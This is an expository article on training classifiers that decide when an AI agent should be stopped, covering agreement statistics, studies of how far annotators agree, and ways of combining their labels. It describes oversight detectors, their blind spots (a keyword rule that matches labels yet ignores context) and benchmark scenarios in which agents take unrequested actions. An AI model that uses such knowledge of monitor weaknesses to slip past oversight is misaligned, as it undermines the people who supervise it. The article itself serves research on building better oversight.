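# Training oversight classifiers when humans disagree about when an agent should be stopped

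## What an intervention detector is and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, editing files or running commands. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. An intervention detector is a second model that reads the run so far and the agent's proposed action, before that action takes effect, and returns a probability that someone should stop the agent. "Stop" here covers any interruption, whether a pause, a question to the user, a redirection or an outright block.

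Developers usually build a detector by having annotators mark the steps in agent runs where they would have stopped the agent, then fitting a classifier to those marks. But annotators often mark different steps in the same run. Training still requires a target number for every step, and it isn't obvious what that number should be when one annotator wanted a stop and two did not.

### What the detector reads and returns

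For agents that browse the web, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, write the detector's job as estimating, at each step $t$,

$$p(y_t = 1 \mid o_t, \hat{a}_t, \tau_{t-1}).$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the person intervenes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The observation $o_t$ is a screenshot of the current page and a text outline of its elements, $\hat{a}_t$ is the action the agent proposes, and $\tau_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier observations and actions. The detector also needs the user's instruction in some form, because whether a click on "buy" is a mistake depends on what the user asked for. Guo and colleagues fine-tune a language model to answer with one of two fixed words, which mean either asking the user or letting the agent continue.

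The usual training loss for such a classifier is cross-entropy. If $p_t$ is the detector's probability of a stop at step $t$, the loss over all labelled steps is

$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log p_t + (1 - y_t)\log(1 - p_t) \,\right].$$

If an annotator marked a stop at a step, a detector that gave the step a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the total loss stops falling. The formula also allows values of $y_t$ between 0 and 1. If one annotator in three wanted a stop, a developer can set $y_t$ to 1/3, and the loss for that step is then lowest at $p_t = 1/3$. The treatment of disagreement therefore depends on the value of $y_t$ that somebody chooses for each step before training starts.

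The detector outputs a probability, so someone also has to pick a threshold above which the system interrupts the agent. A lower threshold causes more false stops (interruptions nobody needed) but fewer missed stops.

### The 2017 blocker

The idea of learning a detector from a person's interventions goes back at least to *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). The paper addressed reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, in settings where some errors are too harmful to make even once. A human overseer watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. Each pair of game state and proposed action was labelled blocked or not blocked. An image classifier, the "Blocker", learned from these labels by cross-entropy to imitate the overseer, then replaced them. The team wanted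 almost no missed stops and accepted false ones, so they set the threshold low and raised it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker let through no catastrophes. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Disagreement hardly arose in this set-up. Two of the paper's authors played the overseer, and they had defined "catastrophe" in advance. In Pong it meant that the paddle went too near the bottom of the screen, and in Road Runner that the player lost a life on the first level. Labels could therefore be checked against these definitions and corrected. When an early Blocker failed at Road Runner, the team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version let through deaths at a twentieth of the earlier rate. Labels for a web agent can't be corrected this way,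 because there is no such rule for deciding when it has strayed far enough from its user's wishes to be interrupted.

Stops were rare in the same experiments. While the human was watching Pong, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, the rate was closer to one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues estimated that, at that rate, collecting the 120 positive examples their Blocker needed would have taken 110 days of human labelling.

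*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes robotics systems that learn from human takeovers, including one that treats the onset of an intervention as a negative reward for the robot. In most of these systems, the operator still decides when to step in. *UniIntervene++* instead uses a learned agent to decide when to intervene, and keeps human takeover as a backup.

### Recorded runs and live runs

Labels for a detector come from two kinds of situation, and they support different training targets.

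Because a recorded run is already finished, any number of people can label the same steps. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three annotators independently label the same 56 actions from a software-debugging run, using one rubric. Their agreement was barely better than chance. With three labels per step, a developer can use the majority label, keep the soft label (the share of annotators behind each choice), or fit a separate model to each annotator. The drawback is that the annotators are judging a task that isn't theirs, and nothing happens to them if they flag too much or too little.

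Live labels come from the person using the agent. Guo and colleagues had 20 users each complete 20 web tasks alongside an agent, 400 runs in all, and logged every step at which a user paused the agent or took over. These are real decisions by people with a stake in the result. But an intervention changes the steps that follow, and nobody else labels the step where the user intervened. Although ten of the 20 tasks were the same for every participant, they don't provide repeated labels, because each participant's run could take a different path through the website.

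Each live step has exactly one label, 0 or 1, so there is no majority or vote share to compute and no way to measure agreement. Even Krippendorff's alpha, the coefficient best suited to incomplete data, needs at least two ratings of an item, and items with a single rating have to be dropped from the calculation (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*). Users can therefore disagree often without the dataset showing it. The 0s are also weaker evidence than the 1s, since a user who let a step pass may have approved of it or may not have been watching.

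Live data can support a model of an individual user or a group of users, because each user makes decisions over many steps. Guo and colleagues sorted their users into four groups by how often, how heavily and how late they intervened and whether they handed control back. They trained a separate model for each of three groups, leaving out the fourth because its runs contained no interventions. A detector trained on all users' live labels together will learn roughly how often users interrupt at a given kind of step. This rate resembles a soft label, but it mixes differences between users with differences between steps that the model treats as the same. To get actual vote shares for live steps, a researcher can replay the run up to the intervention for more people, who are then labeling a recorded run.

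### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of steps to which two annotators gave the same label. It is misleading when stops are rare. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) repeats an example from *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two annotators who label at random in those proportions will match on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

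Agreement coefficients correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given each annotator's own base rate (the share of steps that annotator flags). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance.

Take a run of 100 steps. Annotators A and B each flag five, and two of the flags fall on the same steps.

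| | B: stop | B: continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A: continue | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 steps, so raw agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is still 90.5%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. In Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, the general form is

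$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

with $D_o$ the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of annotators and tolerates gaps in the data, which is why it turns up wherever three or more people label a run. For two annotators and a yes-or-no label it reduces to

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{o_{01}}{n_0\, n_1}.$$

In the example, $n$ is the 200 labels, $n_0$ the 190 "continue" labels, $n_1$ the 10 "stop" labels, and $o_{01}$ the six steps on which A and B disagree. Alpha is 1 − 199 × 6 / 1900, again about 0.37. For two annotators with complete data, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls them mathematically equivalent. They differ because alpha pools all annotators' labels to calculate chance agreement and adjusts for sample size. On Krippendorff's ten-item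 example, alpha is 0.095 and kappa works out to 0.091.

Kappa is low despite only six disagreements in a hundred steps because stops are rare. If A and B had each flagged 50 steps and still disagreed on six, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. With five flags each, chance agreement is 90.5%, which leaves only 9.5 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. Within that narrow range, one more shared flag raises kappa from 0.37 to 0.58, and one fewer lowers it to 0.16. If B never flags anything, kappa is exactly zero however high the raw agreement is. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports such a case from its own data.

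Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and they disagree about how serious a defect it is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the coefficients because skewed labels can lower alpha and kappa even when judges mostly agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* adds Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected by imbalanced labels. In the worked example, AC1 is about 0.93, so the same hundred steps show near-perfect agreement by AC1 and poor agreement by kappa.

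For stops, kappa, the lower figure, is more informative than AC1. AC1 is high because A and B agree on 92 steps where neither saw a reason to interrupt, and the purpose of a detector is not to find those steps. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, by contrast, the common label was that an output was correct, and the annotators were there to check correctness, so agreement on that label deserved credit. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ignores the steps that neither annotator flagged. Like kappa, it is low, at 0.40 when B's flags are scored as predictions of A's. Plain accuracy is misleading for detectors for the same reason that AC1 is misleading here. On the test steps of Guo and colleagues, a baseline that never stops the agent is right 85.3% of the time and catches no interventions.

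A kappa of 0.37 still isn't comparable across datasets, because the raw agreement it corresponds to depends on how often stops occur. If stops occurred at half of all steps, the same kappa would correspond to raw agreement of about 68%. For this reason, Zapf and colleagues warn against interpreting coefficients on a fixed scale of "fair" or "substantial".

Kappa also ignores how close together two flags are in time. Suppose A and B notice the same five widely spaced problems, but B always flags one step later than A. They share no flags and disagree on ten steps, so kappa is −0.05, the same as if they had flagged ten unrelated moments. Alpha can give partial credit when two labels are close in value, such as "mild" and "moderate" on a severity scale, but it compares labels only within a step, so it gives no credit for flags on neighbouring steps. Researchers who divide texts into segments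 have measures that give credit for near misses. James lists several, including WindowDiff and boundary edit distance, but cautions that their scores have no standard interpretation. To score a detector against a user, Guo and colleagues use a timing measure that penalises each false alarm before the real intervention in proportion to the squared distance between them in steps. Tolerating near misses makes sense when an agent is going round in circles, because one step more or less makes no difference, but not when it is about to send an email, because a flag one step late arrives after the email has gone.

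### Four positions on divided labels

Language researchers have debated for years how to handle annotators' disagreements in tasks such as spotting toxic comments, and *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys the resulting methods. When the disagreement is about stopping an agent, some researchers hold that each step has a single right label and that votes are noisy readings of it. They would have developers merge the votes, by majority or with a statistical model of annotators' errors, and train on the result. Others would train the detector to predict the soft label, which is the spread of votes, as Modgil proposes for the timing of interventions. Perspectivists, who think differing judgments are worth keeping, would build annotator-specific models that predict what a particular person, user or group would say. Others think the question itself is the problem, and would ask annotators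 something different or replace their opinions with outcome labels, which record what happened, or would have happened, when the agent continued.

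## How far people agree on when to stop an agent

In the most direct measurement, by Modgil, three annotators judging the same software-debugging run agreed barely more often than chance. Other studies of agents report much better agreement, but most gave annotators a narrower question and a clearer rule for answering it.

### One run, three annotators

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, was fixing a bug in the rotation code of astropy, a Python library for astronomers. It took 56 actions and fixed the bug, though it struggled for a long stretch in the middle. The record of each action contains the agent's stated reasoning, its tool call and the result.

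The annotators worked independently with the same written rubric and answered three yes-or-no questions about each action. Should the agent pause, for instance because it was about to repeat a failing strategy or do something destructive? Should it reflect, because it kept rerunning tests without changing its approach? Should it clarify what it didn't understand, because it was searching aimlessly or making edits unrelated to the error? Under the rubric, interventions were meant to be the exception.

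Annotator A flagged 8 actions, B flagged 6 and C flagged 15, counting flags of any type. No action was flagged by all three. The kappas in the table below are Modgil's, and the other columns are calculated from the published flag counts.

| Pair | Actions both flagged | Shared flags expected by chance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.9 | 85.7% | 0.349 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.1 | 69.6% | 0.092 |
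| B and C | 0 | 1.6 | 62.5% | −0.181 |

A and B agree to some extent. A and C agree little more than they would if they had placed their flags at random, and B and C agree less. Modgil notes that kappa falls when annotators place very different numbers of flags, but even with 6 and 15 flags, B and C could have reached a kappa of 0.49.

Krippendorff's alpha for all three together is 0.047. A standard-error calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 56 actions as independent, but neighbouring actions in a run resemble each other.

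Agreement on the type of stop was also patchy. C chose "clarify" for 13 of 15 flags and never chose "pause", B mostly chose "reflect", and A used all three. Alpha is 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 for "clarify", and it is uninformative for "pause" because C never used it. Modgil describes a late sequence of actions that one annotator marked "clarify", another "reflect", and the third a mixture of "pause" and "reflect". All three had noticed trouble in that part of the run. The coefficients don't count near misses as agreement, so the location figures may understate how much the annotators agreed.

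The published figures also exclude one annotator's first pass, which marked 53 of the 56 actions "clarify". The annotator had apparently taken the job to be describing each step. Modgil discarded that pass and had the annotator start again with a clearer brief, which stressed how rare flags should be. The annotator then flagged at most 15 actions. How many stops an annotator wants evidently depends a good deal on how they read the instructions, and a team that never looked at the raw counts could have trained on the discarded labels.

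Disagreement on this scale limits how well any detector can score. Treating one annotator's flags as predictions of another's gives an F1 of 0.43 for A and B, 0.26 for A and C, and zero for B and C. A detector that imitated one of these annotators perfectly would therefore score no higher than 0.43 when tested against another.

The agreement results come from one run, labelled by three people, in a study by a single author. Modgil accepts that the study cannot show how large the disagreement would be across a wider population of annotators. A later version of the paper corrects two errors in the explanation of why a separate monitor, which modelled the agent's "frustration", kept firing once it had started. The monitor was not used in the annotation, and the agreement results are the same in both versions.

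### Twenty-three stops, six or none

Together, the annotators placed 29 flags on 23 actions. Six actions got two flags and the other 17 got one. A developer who wants one label per action needs a rule for combining these flags.

| Rule for labelling an action "stop" | Stops among the 56 actions | Accuracy of a detector that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator flagged it | 23 (41%) | 59% |
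| At least two flagged it (majority) | 6 (11%) | 89% |
| All three flagged it | 0 | 100% |

If all three annotators must agree, there are no examples of actions to stop, and a detector that never interrupts has the lowest training loss. Requiring a majority leaves six examples. Accepting any flag gives 23, but on 17 of those actions two of the three annotators would have let the agent continue.

The choice of rule also decides whose judgment the detector learns. A flagged all six majority stops, B flagged three of them, and C flagged the other three. The majority label is therefore A's list with two actions removed, and it drops half of B's flags and 12 of C's 15. If any single flag counts as a stop, C accounts for 15 of the 23 stops, including 12 that nobody else marked. A developer who reported only that "three annotators labelled the data" would hide that one of them had largely determined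 the target.

Adding annotators would not make the rules agree, because each new person can only lengthen the list of actions flagged by at least one person and shorten the list flagged by everyone. Soft labels here put 33 actions at zero, 17 at one third and six at two thirds. They only postpone the choice between rules until someone sets the detector's threshold.

The same choice affects testing. Modgil scored the study's detectors against a single annotator and declined to rescore them against the six majority actions. That set emerged only after Modgil had seen the detectors' outputs, so switching to it would have risked choosing a target to match the predictions.

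### Agreement on single decisions

Pochampally (2026), in *DELEGATIONBENCH*, gave annotators a simpler task. Each of the benchmark's 156 short scenarios contains a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. Three computer-science students who had not helped build the benchmark chose one of four responses: let the agent act, or stop it by having it ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

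Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all (95% interval 0.44 to 0.64) and 0.437 on the choice among four responses. All three students gave the same response on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and gave three different responses on seven.

Alpha was much higher for Pochampally's students (0.543) than for Modgil's annotators (0.047), although raw agreement was similar. Two of the students agreed on whether to act 77% of the time, and two of Modgil's annotators gave an action the same label 73% of the time on average. Most of the agreement in Modgil's run came from actions that neither annotator flagged. When one annotator flagged an action, a given colleague had also flagged it only 21% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance. For the students in DelegationBench, the equivalent figure is 79%, compared with 55% by chance. The students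 therefore agreed more often on when to stop, and their higher alpha isn't just a result of how common stops were.

They still disagreed on scenarios that had an intended answer. Pochampally wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent lacks a fact it needs. In one, the user tells the agent to archive "the final report", and two files have that name. The ten language models in the study asked for the missing fact on every attempt. Most of the students asked for it on only eight of the 12, and on three they let the agent go ahead.

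People and models differed most on actions the user had not requested. Pochampally wrote 48 matched pairs of scenarios, and the two versions in each pair were meant to differ in only one feature. In 12 pairs that feature was scope, meaning whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, for example, the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 pm. The user has asked for this in one version, but only for a review of tomorrow's calendar in the other. Without the request, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The three students' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and the majority still favoured acting in eight of the 12 out-of-scope versions. The drop for individual students ranged from 8 to 58 points.

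Pochampally offers several possible reasons, including that the students read the user's delegation more broadly than intended and that three people are a small sample. Whatever the reason, a detector trained on the majority label would learn to allow most of these unrequested actions. The majority label doesn't show that votes across the 12 out-of-scope versions were almost evenly divided, with 19 for acting and 17 against.

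Labels from models would have looked more reliable than the students' labels. Pochampally took each model's most frequent answer over five attempts as its label and found an alpha of 0.685 among the ten models on whether to act. The comparison with the students is rough because each student's label came from a single attempt. The models also agreed on a stricter standard for scope than the students held, so replacing people with models could raise alpha while moving the labels away from what people chose.

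### A keyword rule that matched the annotators

High agreement with annotators doesn't show that a detector responds to the right things. To demonstrate this, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule after looking at the scenarios. It returns "request" if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information. Otherwise it returns "ask" if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and "act" if none does. The rule matched the students' majority label on 69.1% of scenarios. The ten models scored between 50.6% and 73.4%, and eight of them scored lower than the rule.

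On the 48 matched pairs, however, the rule changed its answer in only 9, whereas the models moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34. Similarly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than the other models did, but its rate of acting didn't change on any of the 12 pairs in which Pochampally made a mistake more serious.

Some of this insensitivity comes from the student annotators. Their votes moved in the intended direction in 20 of the 48 pairs, fewer than for any model. In the pairs about stakes, the majority already preferred a stop in nine-tenths of the low-stakes versions, which left little room for higher stakes to change the result. In the pairs about whether other people would see the result, the majority let the agent act in every version. In addition, 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility changed something besides the intended factor, such as whether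 the task could succeed at all.

The 9 of 48 result is useful as a warning about scoring, not as a measure of how wrong the keyword rule is. A detector can match majority labels fairly well by picking up words that tend to accompany stops, but it will then fail when the situation changes and the words stay the same. Because the overall score looks fine, a developer can find this failure only by testing on pairs of cases that use the same words in different situations.

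When Pochampally replaced the open question with a written policy that determined the right answer, three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaging their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. They also made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from a retail customer service benchmark. No people took part in these tests, so they don't show that annotators would agree as well under the same policies, but the studies with the highest human agreement did give their annotators something similar.

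### Studies with higher agreement

Several teams asked annotators to judge finished runs. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two AI researchers independently reviewed 185 runs of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Using the same label definitions and decision procedure, they agreed on whether there was any control failure in 87.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.751. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same runs and reached a kappa of about 0.63 with each researcher.

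In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators marked 160 finished runs as safe or unsafe. The two annotators agreed on 128 runs, or 80%. This raw agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.6 if safe and unsafe verdicts were equally common, and to a lower kappa if one verdict dominated. The 80% is therefore not clearly better than the 77% raw agreement in DelegationBench, even though the SAGE annotators could see how each run ended and had a short statement of the boundary the agent was supposed to respect.

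*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests much higher agreement, since a review of 1,000 runs changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts. But the five reviewers were on the author team and were checking existing labels, and Li and colleagues describe the review as a correction pass, not a study of agreement. They also had three graduate students independently diagnose 50 unsafe runs. The students matched the audited labels 85% of the time on where the risk came from, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had failed.

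*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a phone. Two professionals from the internet industry marked the agent's next action as safe, unsafe or useless, based on the user's instruction, the recent history, the current screen and a written protocol that set out what the agent could do without asking. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.781 on 158 representative actions. It was only slightly lower, at 0.748, on 40 borderline actions chosen for being difficult, though the interval for that figure is wide (0.57 to 0.91).

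In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), two language models used a list of fourteen triggers to label each action in a run as one to execute, ask about or refuse. The authors settled the models' disagreements and audited the whole test set, and they report 92% human agreement with the result.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports the highest kappa, in the smallest environment. An agent received one-line requests about a workspace of three items, and the study looked only at whether it asked the user a question when just one item fitted the request. A fixed rule that was given the correct item determined when to intervene, and an independent annotator then judged 60 episodes without seeing the rule's output. Kappa between the annotator and the rule was 0.900. In a separate blind study, also of 60 episodes, the same annotator's kappa was 0.791, or 0.921 after three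 mistyped answers were corrected, so a few typing errors can change kappa considerably in a sample of this size.

| Study | What annotators judged | What they judged it by | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modgil | Each of 56 consecutive actions | Rubric with examples of trouble | Alpha 0.05 |
| Pochampally | One proposed action per scenario | Definitions of four responses | Alpha 0.54 (act or not) |
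| Jia and colleagues | A finished run | The run's stated safety boundary | 80% raw |
| *LocalLSTC* | A finished run | Definitions of control failures | Kappa 0.75 |
| Tang and colleagues | One preselected action | Written protocol | Kappa 0.78 (0.75 on borderline cases) |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | One action at a time | Fourteen listed triggers | 92% raw |
| Zavattari and colleagues | A short episode | Whether the request was ambiguous | Kappa 0.90, person against rule |

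### Why the figures differ

The size of the unit being judged explains only part of the difference in agreement shown in the table. Verdicts on whole runs match more easily because two annotators can both call a run unsafe while having different moments in mind. The moment is what matters for a detector, though, and ATBench, for one, has no labels for individual steps. But Tang and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of almost 0.8 on single actions, which someone had already picked out for them. Modgil's annotators had to search 56 consecutive actions for the right moments, and when a problem builds up over ten actions, annotators could flag any of the ten.

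The rule that annotators apply seems to matter more. In Pochampally's study, two reviewers from the same lab answered two questions about the same sample of 200 tool calls. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a call carried out the intended action, with a kappa of 0.687. Their optional judgments about whether the call was correct had a kappa of only 0.173. Reviewers could check the intended action against the scenario, but they had to decide for themselves what "correct" required.

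In the phone study, Tang and colleagues scored the same 200 stored outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro under two protocols. The share labelled safe was 62.5% under the strict protocol and 36% under the "minimal" one. Without a protocol, two annotators could easily have disagreed about those cases, since each could have had a different but reasonable idea of what a phone agent may do unasked. The protocol settled that question for them. High agreement under a protocol is therefore evidence that people can apply it, but not that users would have chosen it.

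Modgil's annotators also had a rubric, and all three used the same wording. But whether an agent is "searching aimlessly" is a matter of opinion, whereas anyone can count how many items in a three-item workspace fit a request. The discarded first pass suggests that annotators could misread even the rubric's purpose.

Some agreement figures are probably higher, by an unknown amount, because the annotators were close to the authors. People who helped write a definition will tend to resolve its gaps in the same way. *SAFETY SENTRY* had its own authors arbitrate the labels and then audit them. In the study by Zavattari and colleagues, the two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.967, but one was the paper's first author, who also had identifiers on screen that encoded the right answers and reports not having noticed them. But Tang and colleagues' annotators worked in product operations and never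 saw the reference labels, so a high kappa is possible without insiders when the protocol is explicit.

The sampling of cases differs just as much. Benchmark builders look for situations in which something is at stake. The first round of screening for the phone benchmark reduced 14,684 steps to 885 candidates, and the final set has 700 cases. In DelegationBench, the students wanted a stop in 55% of their answers. This selection removes the long stretches in which the agent does something slightly odd and an annotator might or might not object. It also makes stops common, which tends to raise kappa.

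Raw agreement can be high simply because nearly all the labels are the same. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) had people check whether sets of test scenarios met their design rules, and found that repeat labels agreed 92.2% to 99.5% of the time. But between 97% and 99.7% of the scenarios passed. Two people who ticked "pass" at random in those proportions would agree 94% to 99% of the time, so figures in that range are weak evidence that the checkers noticed the same faults.

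A deployed detector runs on ordinary consecutive steps, few of which need a stop. In the live data behind *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, users intervened at about 15% of the test steps, although they differed in how much of the work they took over and how readily they handed it back. Modgil's annotators flagged a similar share of actions, 17% on average, far below the 55% in DelegationBench. In its sampling and its lack of a decisive rule, Modgil's run is the closest of these datasets to what a general-purpose detector has to learn from, but it is also by far the smallest. Until someone repeats the exercise on many runs with more annotators, a developer should expect agreement on when to stop to fall well short of the 0.75 to 0.90 in the rule-based studies, and should measure it before choosing a training target.

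## The case for a single label per step

An operator that runs agents for thousands of people needs to know what its detector is supposed to stop. If two users gave the same instruction and both their agents are about to delete a folder of old invoices, either both runs should stop or neither should. When a user complains about a missed stop, the operator needs a rule to point to and a record of how it labelled similar steps. An auditor needs the same record to check the detector. A single label per step, assigned under one written standard, provides that rule and record. With only a list of votes, someone still has to decide whether one flag out of three means the agent should stop.

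Some votes are also mistakes. Annotators skim, misread a command or lose track of what happened in a long run. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators on four language tasks gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. A detector trained on every vote learns from the mistakes too. Pooling the votes into one label cancels out many of these mistakes, as long as different annotators make them at different steps.

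### How current datasets arrive at one label

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, built a detector for coding agents using single labels. GPT-5.5 labelled actions from recorded runs, choosing between allowing the action, redirecting the agent and pausing for human help. It followed guidelines written by people and had access to each run's outcome. For every candidate stop, it had to consider whether the problem threatened the task, whether the agent was already recovering, and what loss the stop would prevent. Human auditors then rejected 25.3% of the candidate stops, so the label for about a quarter of them depended on whether GPT-5.5 or the auditors made the final decision.

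The finished dataset has 6,923 actions with one label each. With a small detector trained on it, one agent completed 22 of 50 software tasks, up from 15. The agent completed eight tasks that it had failed without the detector, and failed one that it had completed. A detector can evidently learn a single standard and be useful, although Zhao and colleagues did not compare this detector with one trained on divided votes.

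Other teams give the disputed cases to an adjudicator. *SAFETY SENTRY* used its own authors for this. In computer-aided diagnosis, an adjudicator or "super-expert" often decides when radiologists are tied, according to *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010). Adjudication makes someone accountable for each label, but it leaves the hardest steps to one person's judgment.

Another option is to leave disputed items out. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two people label 216 agent runs as safe, unsafe or failed, to check a language model that scores runs for their benchmark. The two people agreed on 210. Chen and colleagues excluded the other six and found that the model matched the human label on 202 of the 210, or 96.2%. Counting all six as errors would have lowered the figure only to 93.5%.

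Excluding disputed cases is harmless there because there were so few of them. In Pochampally's DelegationBench, it would remove 77 of the 156 scenarios. In Modgil's debugging run, it would remove every action that any of the three annotators flagged.

One argument for dropping disputed items is that mistakes on them matter less. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue that when annotators split six to four over whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible. They weight each error by the size of the majority. With three annotators, their formula would make an error on a two-to-one item count 29% as much as an error on a unanimous one. On a large set of online comments, a classifier with a 5.3% error rate had a weighted error of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on divided items. But training only on the items with the clearest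 majorities gave no consistent improvement. The weighting is also a poor fit for decisions about stopping an agent, because the damage from a deleted database doesn't depend on how many annotators noticed the command.

### Majority voting

The usual argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has a correct answer, and voters err independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, then the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote among five is right 84% of the time.

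The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version in which jurors must be right more often than not when the defendant is guilty, and also when the defendant is innocent. The equivalent here is that annotators must flag more than half of the steps that truly need a stop, rather than just being right about most steps overall.

Suppose that 5% of steps need a stop, and that each annotator independently flags 40% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Each annotator then labels about 92% of all steps correctly, and a majority vote of three raises this to about 96%. But the majority of three catches only 35% of the true stops, and a majority of five catches 32%. Adding annotators therefore makes the labels more accurate overall but misses more of the true stops, which are the most important examples for training the detector.

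### The Dawid–Skene method

Majority voting also counts a careless annotator as heavily as a careful one. Weighting them properly requires their error rates, and measuring those seems to require the true labels, which nobody has. Dawid and Skene solved this problem for patient records by estimating the true answers and the error rates together (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979).

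For a yes-or-no label, the method assumes that each step has an unobserved true label and that a share $\pi$ of steps truly need a stop. Annotator $j$ has a sensitivity $\alpha_j$, the probability of flagging a step that needs a stop, and a specificity $\beta_j$, the probability of passing a step that doesn't. Raykar and colleagues give the computation in the following form.

1. For each step $i$, set a provisional probability $\mu_i$ that it needs a stop, equal to the share of annotators who flagged it.
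2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct and estimate the error rates. With $y_{ij} = 1$ for a flag and 0 otherwise,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}.$$

   The estimate of $\pi$ is the average of the $\mu_i$.
3. Treat the error rates as correct and recompute each $\mu_i$ with Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\pi\, a_i}{\pi\, a_i + (1-\pi)\, b_i}.$$

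Here $a_i$ is the probability of the votes on step $i$ if the step needs a stop, and $b_i$ is their probability if it doesn't.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers converge.

This is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points.

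To see what step 3 does, suppose that 5% of steps need a stop and that three annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. One of them flags a step and the other two don't. If the step needs a stop, those votes have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. If it doesn't, their probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. The posterior probability of a true stop is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.096}{0.05 \times 0.096 + 0.95 \times 0.045} \approx 0.10.$$

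| Flags out of three | Share of votes | Probability that the step needs a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 76% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% |

A developer can train on these probabilities directly or round them to 0 and 1. Either way, they differ from soft labels. When one of three annotators flags a step, the soft label is 0.33 but the Dawid–Skene estimate is 0.10, because a lone flag is more often a mistake than a correct call when stops are rare.

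Rounding gives the same answer as the majority here when annotators are equally good, but the results can differ when some are better than others. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) includes a case in which two mediocre annotators choose a category that covers 20% of items and a better annotator chooses the other. The method gives the majority's answer a probability of only 11%. According to the paper, a biased annotator can still be informative, because the method corrects for a known bias, and someone who answers without regard to the item has no effect on the result.

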